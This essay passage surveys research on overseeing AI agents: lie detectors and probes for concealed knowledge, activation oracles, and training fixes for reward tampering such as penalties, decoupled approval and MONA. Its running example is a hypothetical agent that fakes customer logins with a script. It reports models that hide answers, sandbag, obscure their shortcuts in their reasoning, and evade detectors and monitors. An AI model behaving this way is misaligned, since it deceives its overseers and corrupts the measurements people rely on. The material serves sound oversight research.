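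*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a test from criminal investigations, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger response to the true one. The adapted test uses multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, Dingeto subtracts the average activation for the wrong options from the activation for the correct one. The average of these differences over all the questions is a direction, w.

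For a new question, each option j has an activation x_j and gets the score

r_j = ⟨x_j, w⟩

which measures how far the activation points along w. The option with the highest score is the one the model appears to recognize as correct. Suppose four options score 0.2, 1.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and the model chooses the last. The gap of 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1 suggests that it recognized the second option and gave a different answer.

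Dingeto tested the method on eight models instructed to answer falsely. It identified the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions whose answers the models did not know, and 25% for guessing. It reached 85% on a model trained to underperform. But when developers had used "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove knowledge, accuracy fell to the level seen on questions whose answers the model had never known. The method can therefore help an overseer distinguish a model that conceals an answer from one that doesn't have it.

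The direction w also affects the model's choices. Adding it to the activations for a wrong option made Google's Gemma 2 choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

These results don't settle the vault problem. People already know the answers to Dingeto's questions, so w could represent either the correct answer or the answer an informed person would call correct. Looking inside the model also added less than the accuracy figures suggest. On one model that other researchers had altered to block its knowledge, Dingeto's detector separated concealed answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.848. A detector that used only the model's outward behavior scored 0.860, and the two together scored 0.899. Dingeto also warns that a model trained to disguise what it recognizes can defeat the method.

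*MechELK* (2026) describes a more elaborate approach that locates the parts of a model that seem to carry knowledge, tests whether they affect its answers, and then steers the model to express what they contain. The method identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. This hit rate does not measure how often the method would credit a model with knowledge it lacks.

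### Asking a second model to read the first

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that oracles trained on varied tasks could handle unfamiliar ones, and matched or beat the best earlier interpretability tools on tests that involved finding hidden information. An overseer could ask an oracle "Does the model think a script opened this session?" without first building a probe for that question.

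An oracle's answer can be wrong, and the error may be hard to detect. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) examined oracles that tried to identify a secret word known to another model. Without any labeled examples, the researchers could rank the oracles' answers by confidence with an AUROC above 0.66. This ranking would help an auditor decide which answers to check first, but it is too weak to replace checking.

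The same paper cites Jakkli and colleagues, who found that about half of oracles' free-form answers were too generic to check. They also warned that an oracle can reconstruct the text the other model was reading and answer from that, without using the model's internal state. Such an oracle would resemble a human simulator because both reason from the visible evidence. This could only produce wrong answers in the secret-word tests, since the word never appeared in the text, but in an ordinary audit the answers could look right until the evidence was misleading.

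Training an oracle more closely on the models it will audit may not help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle trained on activations from models with secret words could become unable to read particular concepts instead of getting better at reading them.

An auditor looking for an unknown secret has the hardest task, with no list of possible answers and no examples. The subscription company has an easier task because it knows which question to ask about each account and can collect examples of accounts where staff have confirmed what happened.

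### Lies that a model learned in training

To test a lie detector, researchers need a model that says something it believes is false. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* (2026) that many earlier tests may not have met this condition. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it or might say it by reflex. They examined seven families of models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

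They therefore trained 13 new models from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Each reveals a hidden belief in its written reasoning but denies it in its answers. One believes the user is a woman. When it translates the user's sentences into French, it uses feminine forms, but if the user asks directly, it denies having any information about their gender.

The researchers then tried four lie detectors. Each detector's score is the average of the share of lies it detected and the share of honest answers it accepted, so guessing gives 0.5.

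| Detector | What it uses | Score on trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | The model's written reasoning | 0.82 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations when someone asks the model whether it lied | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | Activations, with a probe trained on prompted lies and honest answers | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | How likely the model is to answer "yes" or "no" to unrelated questions | 0.50 |

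The last three detectors had scored 0.81 to 0.85 when the original Qwen models lied because a prompt told them to. In their summary of *Did you lie?*, the researchers add that the "Did you lie?" probe still worked when a prompt produced the belief about the user's gender, and failed only when training produced it. Training seems to have weakened the signal the probe relied on.

The reasoning judge had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. This selection bias is hard to avoid, because researchers can confirm a lie only if they have some other way to detect it. They therefore can't test a detector on lies that leave no other evidence.

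Suppose the company used detectors with these scores on the 820 accounts that count as retained, 120 of which are false, and each detector was equally accurate on real and false accounts. A detector scoring 0.65 would flag 78 false accounts and 245 real ones, so 24% of its flags would be correct. One scoring 0.82 would flag about 98 false accounts and 126 real ones, so 44% would be correct.

Cooney and colleagues think that lie detectors may be useful as one tool among several but that current ones cannot support a claim such as "we are 95% confident that this model does not hold this goal." The Apollo probe had looked strong enough for such claims because its developers reported that it caught at least 96% of lies, with false alarms on 1% of honest answers. After correcting a discrepancy in the published code, Cooney and colleagues got a detection rate of 73.2%.

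### Training models to disclose what they know

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, looked for ways to make dishonest models more honest. They used five settings with Claude models and did not let any technique learn from labeled examples of the lies it would face. This restriction matters because an overseer who could label the lies would not need the technique.

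In one setting close to the vault problem, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny doing so. An overseer who can't read the cipher can't tell whether the denial is true. But the model must have understood the instructions, because it also follows ones that never appeared in training.

Across the five settings, the models initially gave honest answers 27% of the time. Training them to answer honestly when users encouraged deception, using examples unrelated to the tests, raised this to 52%. Adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Truth probes and steering the models' activations did worse than these simpler methods.

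Lie detection improved less. Asking a model to judge whether its own earlier statements were true gave an average AUROC of 0.82, or 0.88 with the version trained for honesty. The researchers could not be certain that every false answer was a lie. In a setting where the model solved math problems properly only if the prompt contained a password, it later said that 77% of its wrong solutions were wrong, but it also said this about 40% of its correct ones.

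False confessions are a problem elsewhere too. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, the basis of many earlier test models, yes-or-no questions about whether it had hidden goals or similar behavior. Nobody had trained it to have any, but it confessed on 17% to 27% of the questions. A company that took every confession as proof of tampering would punish honest agents.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family to recognize their own lies. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including cases where models denied their abilities, agreed with users' mistakes or gave false explanations for their choices. Training raised the detectors' AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it covered, but they reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. The detectors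 seem to have learned features specific to each kind of lie, not ones common to all of them.

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers asked it without any special training. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves. Larger models may therefore make it easier to detect lies about facts that people can check. The results are weaker evidence about facts that people can't check, because the researchers needed to know the truth to calculate the scores.

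Starting the answer for the model can also help. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret fact but deny knowing it. They extracted the secret most effectively by writing the first words of a reply and letting the model continue. An auditor might write "The user's gender is" and see what comes next. This needs no access to the model's internals, but the auditor has to guess what kind of secret to look for.

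*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes training models to report behaviors they learned earlier. The training covered a wide variety of behaviors, and the models could then report many others. The researchers left open whether the models were truly examining themselves.

Most of these experiments are weakened by the fact that researchers planted the secret or the lie, usually through brief training on a narrow task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results can depend heavily on how that training was done, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviors will also find ones that arise naturally. An agent that learned to fake logins over months of work might store that knowledge quite differently.

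### When the model does not know

Elicitation can reveal only what a model knows, and an agent can learn to corrupt a measurement without knowing that it does so.

Suppose the company's agent chooses between two emails. Email A is plain, and email B contains a link that logs the customer in with one click. Some customers' mail software opens every link to check for malware, which creates a login even if the customer never reads the email. The agent sees neither the mail software nor the login server. It receives a reward of 1 if the account has a login that month and 0 otherwise. Logins occur in 60% of accounts that get email A and 75% of those that get email B, and the malware checks cause the whole difference.

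Let p be the probability that the agent chooses B. Training adjusts a number θ that sets this probability, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The agent's average reward is

J = 0.60(1 − p) + 0.75p

and a small increase in θ changes it at the rate

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(0.75 − 0.60)

If the agent starts out choosing each email half the time, this rate is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, which is positive, so training makes B more likely. The calculation uses the two login rates but not the reason they differ, so the agent would learn the same preference if email B had won back 15% of customers. Nothing in this training requires the agent to represent malware checks, so even an honest agent might have nothing to report.

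The argument about the vault still holds because its predictor has to forecast a detailed video. One sign of knowledge that Christiano and colleagues list is a feature of the model's computation that tracks the fact and helps the model perform well. A model that predicts only whether each account has a login could do fairly well by learning that email B produces more logins. A model that also has to predict how long each session lasts and which pages it includes would benefit from distinguishing two-second visits by software from visits by people. The company can therefore make useful knowledge more likely by training a separate predictor on detailed measurements.

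Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of their models had no access to the causes of their own answers. In one setting, earlier examples had taught the models to choose whichever answer had a star beside it. The models then chose wrong answers with stars and justified them with plausible arguments that never mentioned the star. If the part of the model that writes the explanation has no information about the star's effect, the explanation is wrong but hides nothing. Training such a model to confess would require it to report information it doesn't have. Hopkins and colleagues did not examine the models' internals to test this suggestion.

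Records of reward hacking sometimes show that an agent knew about the shortcut it exploited, and sometimes do not. Among the seven agents that Prasad and colleagues examined for signs of this awareness, Kimi K2.5 stood out because it showed none in 16 of its 34 clear cases (47.1%). But the judges could see only what the agent wrote and did, so they may have missed knowledge it did not write down.

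*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a closer connection between knowledge and cheating. In one coding environment, models visibly exploited the grader only once their answers to direct questions showed a working understanding of what it would accept. This makes sense for code, where an agent usually has to understand a grader somewhat before it can trick it. When o3 replaced a grading function, for example, it had to find the function and write a substitute. The agent with two emails, by contrast, only had to repeat a choice that had earned more reward. Elicitation is therefore more promising for tampering that takes planning than for tampering an agent discovers by trial and error.

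Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has harmful goals but is not aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest. They therefore recommend looking for the harmful behavior directly as well as asking the model about it.

Suppose the agent's script created 80 of the company's 120 false accounts, and malware checks created the other 40. A perfect reporter would identify the 80 the agent knows about. The remaining 740 accounts would still include 40 false ones, so the false share would fall from 14.6% to 5.4%. Asking the agent more questions would not reduce that share further. But if staff phoned 50 of the 740 customers at random, and every call to a false account revealed the problem, they would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one false account.

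## Using doubtful measurements in training

The subscription company's log passes every check, but 120 of the 820 accounts it lists as retained are false. Managers who only read the figure may make one bad decision, but training the agent on it rewards use of the script, so next month's figure will probably be even less reliable.

The company can do four things about this:

- discard the cases it suspects and train on the rest
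- inspect cases and correct their labels
- penalize the agent whenever a detector suspects tampering
- change the training so that tampering does not pay

To compare them, suppose the agent works on one dormant account at a time and earns a reward of 1 if the account has a login that month. An honest email brings back 20% of customers. A crude script always produces a login, but the detector flags it 90% of the time. A quiet script, which spreads its logins over the day and browses a few pages, also always produces a login, and the detector flags it only 5% of the time. We'll assume for now that the detector never flags a customer who really came back.

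| What the company does | Average reward: honest email | Crude script | Quiet script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on the count as logged | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Discards flagged cases | 0.2 | 1, on the 10% of cases that remain | 1, on the 95% that remain |
| Inspects flagged cases and corrects them | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Inspects a random 10% and weights the corrections | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives flagged cases a reward of −1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.9 |

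Changing the training is not in the table because it replaces the login count with a different kind of reward.

### Discarding cases or correcting them

A detector with a score of 0.93, like the best one on the vault data, would flag 114 of the false accounts and 230 of the real ones. If the company discards all 344, only 6 of the 476 accounts it keeps are false, but it loses a third of its real successes.

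Discarding doubtful measurements also doesn't penalize the agent when it gets caught, and every fake that survives still earns the full reward. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that removing suspect data preserves the incentive to tamper if the detector has any loophole.

Phoning the 344 flagged customers would take 86 hours at 15 minutes each. If the calls always revealed the truth, the company would keep all 700 real successes and still have only 6 false ones. The quiet script would still be worth using, though, because the detector rarely flags it for checking.

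Random inspection treats both scripts alike. Let m be the logged reading (1 for a login), y what an inspector finds and q the chance of inspection. The company pays a reward of m for an account that nobody inspects, and for an inspected account it pays

m + (y − m)/q

The average reward is then m + q(y − m)/q = y, the true outcome. With q = 10%, a fake earns 1 nine times out of ten and −9 the other time, which averages zero. Checking 10% of the 820 accounts takes about 82 calls, or 20 hours. The occasional large corrections make training noisier, so the agent will need more cases to learn as much.

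If a fake fools the inspector a fraction f of the time, its average reward is f. Faking earns more reward than the honest email once f exceeds 20%, so calls that expose only half of the false accounts would not be enough. Training would also favor the fakes that fool the inspector most often.

Correct labels may not be enough either. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes a model that learned to reward hack even though its training labels were right. Among the training examples analyzed, 50% had reasoning that mentioned a test case, 32% had reasoning that stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% had reasoning that identified a test as incorrect. The model may have picked up a preoccupation with the tests from this reasoning, even where the final answers were fine. The company might therefore want to check how its agent reached a success before training on it.

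### How a penalty selects for what the detector misses

A penalty makes the crude script's average reward negative (0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8). The quiet script still averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, more than four times the reward for the honest email.

Suppose the agent starts by using the honest email 90% of the time, the crude script 9% and the quiet script 1%. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each round multiplies the probability of each method by e^r, where r is the method's average reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

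| Rounds of training | Honest email | Crude script | Quiet script | Cases flagged | Share of fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 8.2% | 82% |
| 3 | 91% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 9% |
| 5 | 73% | 0.05% | 27% | 1.4% | 5% |
| 10 | 8% | Almost 0% | 92% | 4.6% | 5% |

After three rounds, faking has only fallen from 10% of cases to just under 9%, and most of it is now the kind that the detector misses. The managers might still conclude that the penalty has nearly stopped the tampering, because flags have fallen by 90%. By round 10, 94% of accounts have a login, up from 28%, but the agent really wins back only 1.5% of customers, down from 18%.

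The detector did not change. It caught 82% of fakes at the start because most were crude, and training then removed the crude ones. A score measured before training is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work on the agent that training produces.

Raising the penalty is of limited help because real detectors also flag honest successes. The penalty would have to be at least 15 to make the quiet script no better than the honest email. If this detector flagged 10% of customers who really came back, a penalty of 15 would reduce the honest email's average reward to 0.2 × (0.9 − 1.5) = −0.12. The agent would do better by sending nothing, and better still by running the quiet script, whose average reward would be 0.2.

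Uesato and colleagues observed this kind of selection in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The feedback the agent learns from is stored as the distance between two blocks in the room, so the agent can change it by pushing them. The researchers trained a neural network to recognize tampering, penalized the agent for suspected tampering, and ended the episode when the network's estimated probability of tampering passed 50%. The network missed no tampering by an ordinary agent that the researchers had held back for testing.

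An agent trained against the detector eventually learned to evade it by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the cutoff. It tampered in 84% of episodes overall, compared with 78% for an agent trained with no detector. Results for ordinary agents varied by about 20 points between runs, so the penalty may not have increased tampering, but it did not prevent it.

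The researchers suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a finished agent. The agent then gets no reward for evading it. The company could still select for evasion by accident, for instance if it trained ten agents and kept the one with the fewest flags.

### A penalty that fell on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to monitor that text for signs of cheating. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) found that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, even when the monitor is weaker than the model it watches. But such a monitor depends on the model's account of what it is doing.

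*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the detailed figures, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

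Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise means it later took 126. The number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number it discussed openly would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only open admissions would have seen a 10% drop, and someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% drop, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

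In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention its shortcuts less. It is weaker evidence about why the shortcuts became more common, because the comparison in the quoted passage covers only the mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't indicate how often Gemini 4 Argon hides a shortcut. They also don't establish that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since training can make a phrase less common without any plan by the model.

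Monitoring the reasoning was still useful at the end of the run, when the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks. This is a reason to keep the monitor out of the reward. In the safety report, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google writes that it avoids training against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, and instead uses what they find to harden its training environments. For the subscription company, this would mean removing the agent's ability to open customer sessions after a monitor caught it doing so, rather than deducting points for the confession.

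A model's account of its actions can mislead a monitor even if nobody has trained the model against that monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a British simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference. The reasoning may have made some violations sound justified.

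### Decoupled approval

The company can try to arrange the training so that the agent gains nothing from tampering, instead of trying to catch it. Uesato and colleagues proposed one way to do this in 2020, called decoupled approval.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent takes an action and receives feedback on that same action. If the action corrupts the feedback, the agent gets a high score for it and learns to repeat it. One remedy is to have a supervisor score every action before the agent carries it out, when the action can't yet have affected the score. Decoupled approval aims for a similar effect without making the agent wait:

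1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current habits. It carries out the first, a, and only asks about the second, k.
2. The supervisor scores how desirable k would be, taking its long-term consequences into account.
3. Training adjusts the probability of k, not of a.

Suppose the agent chooses between an email and a script with equal probability. The supervisor's true scores are 1 for the email and 0 for the script, but running the script adds 10 to whatever score is recorded. In ordinary training, the email earns 1 and the script earns 10, so the agent learns to run the script. With decoupled approval, the agent runs the script half the time, whichever action it asks about. The recorded score therefore averages 1 + 5 = 6 when it asks about the email and 0 + 5 = 5 when it asks about the script. The email still earns 1 more than the script, as it would without tampering.

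In general, let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's true score for k in situation s, and let c be the amount that tampering adds. If π(k | s) is the probability that the agent picks k, the average training update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] E[∇ log π(k | s)]

∇ stands for the change that would make k more likely. The c separates out because the action that caused it is independent of k. The last factor is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so on average only the true scores affect what the agent learns.

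This proof assumes that tampering raises all scores equally. It fails if an action specifically raises its own score, for instance if the agent sends the supervisor a message arguing that login scripts are good for customers. The researchers call such actions self-aggrandizing and say the assumption is too strong for many real settings. The method also requires a supervisor who can accurately judge actions that the agent may never carry out.

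In the room with the apples, decoupled approval worked well.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from the detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action the agent takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from a reward the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

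The last row is the ideal, and its 6% tampering rate presumably comes from accidents, such as bumping into a block. Decoupled approval matched that rate and scored about 7% lower. A second version, which used a different learning algorithm, tampered in 12% of episodes and scored 11.9.

Most of the improvement came from using approval at all. An agent that learned from approval of its own actions, one step at a time, had no reason to seek out the blocks and moved them only when it came across them while gathering apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

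The table leaves out how much supervision the method needs. The approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, and training took about 100 million steps. No person could score that many actions, and a company that already had such a network would have little need for the method. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for the argument about incentives than for any estimate of how much supervision the method would need in practice.

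### Judging each step by its foreseeable value

Some tampering takes preparation. An agent might gain access to customer accounts in the first week and use it in the last. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses such plans with a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

An ordinary agent learns to choose actions that maximize the reward for the current step plus everything it can expect later. With MONA, training credits an action only with

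r_MONA = r^I + r^A

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes that judgment without seeing how things turned out. Later rewards never flow back to the earlier step, so getting access to accounts in week one pays only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer can see the point of each step.

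One of the test environments is a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each block it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want one block in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a block going in. But the agent can push a block in front of the camera and then push both into the hole undetected. If the honest route takes 10 moves and the dishonest one 30, the agent earns 0.90 for the honest route and 1.70 for the dishonest one.

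Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The MONA agent did not, because moving a block in front of the camera earns no immediate reward or approval. The main test used perfect approval scores, calculated from the intended behavior. When the researchers added noise to the scores, a fully short-sighted agent performed the task less reliably. Letting it plan somewhat further ahead restored good performance without leading it to block the camera, even with a lot of noise.

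The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on tasks with two steps:

- **Writing tests, then code.** The model earned a reward for valid and correct tests, and then for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass, for instance by giving them all the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.
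- **Reviewing loans.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality almost never objected. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

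The loan result resembles the one from Google. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics, but one of their runs complicates the comparison. They accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid the information in the tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The reward for good loan decisions was probably enough to produce the hidden signal in that run, without pressure from the monitor.

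MONA gives up some performance by design. An agent trained this way will not learn an excellent strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate, such as the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. In the loan task, MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and ordinary training scored higher. MONA's lower score is a loss only if the extra reward came from better work rather than cheating. In January 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, except where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable. They thought developers could still detect and fix reward hacking in those systems.

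The approval must also be independent of the results. When the researchers based approval on the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the hidden signals returned. The subscription company would make the same mistake if its managers approved whichever plans had raised the login count. Asking managers to predict the count could also fail, because they might correctly predict that a plan will produce logins without noticing that a script will generate them. They should instead judge whether a plan is a good way to keep customers.

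MONA does not prevent cheating that earns reward within a single step. The agent could still earn reward by running a script that opens 120 sessions and raises the count at once. To remove that incentive, the company would have to take the login count out of the agent's reward and rely on the managers' approval of its actions, ideally with decoupling. The agent would then have a reason to make its plans sound better than they are, so the managers would need to understand each step well enough not to be fooled. They could still use the login count, the detector and the phone calls to check the agent's work, as long as nobody fed the results back into its training.
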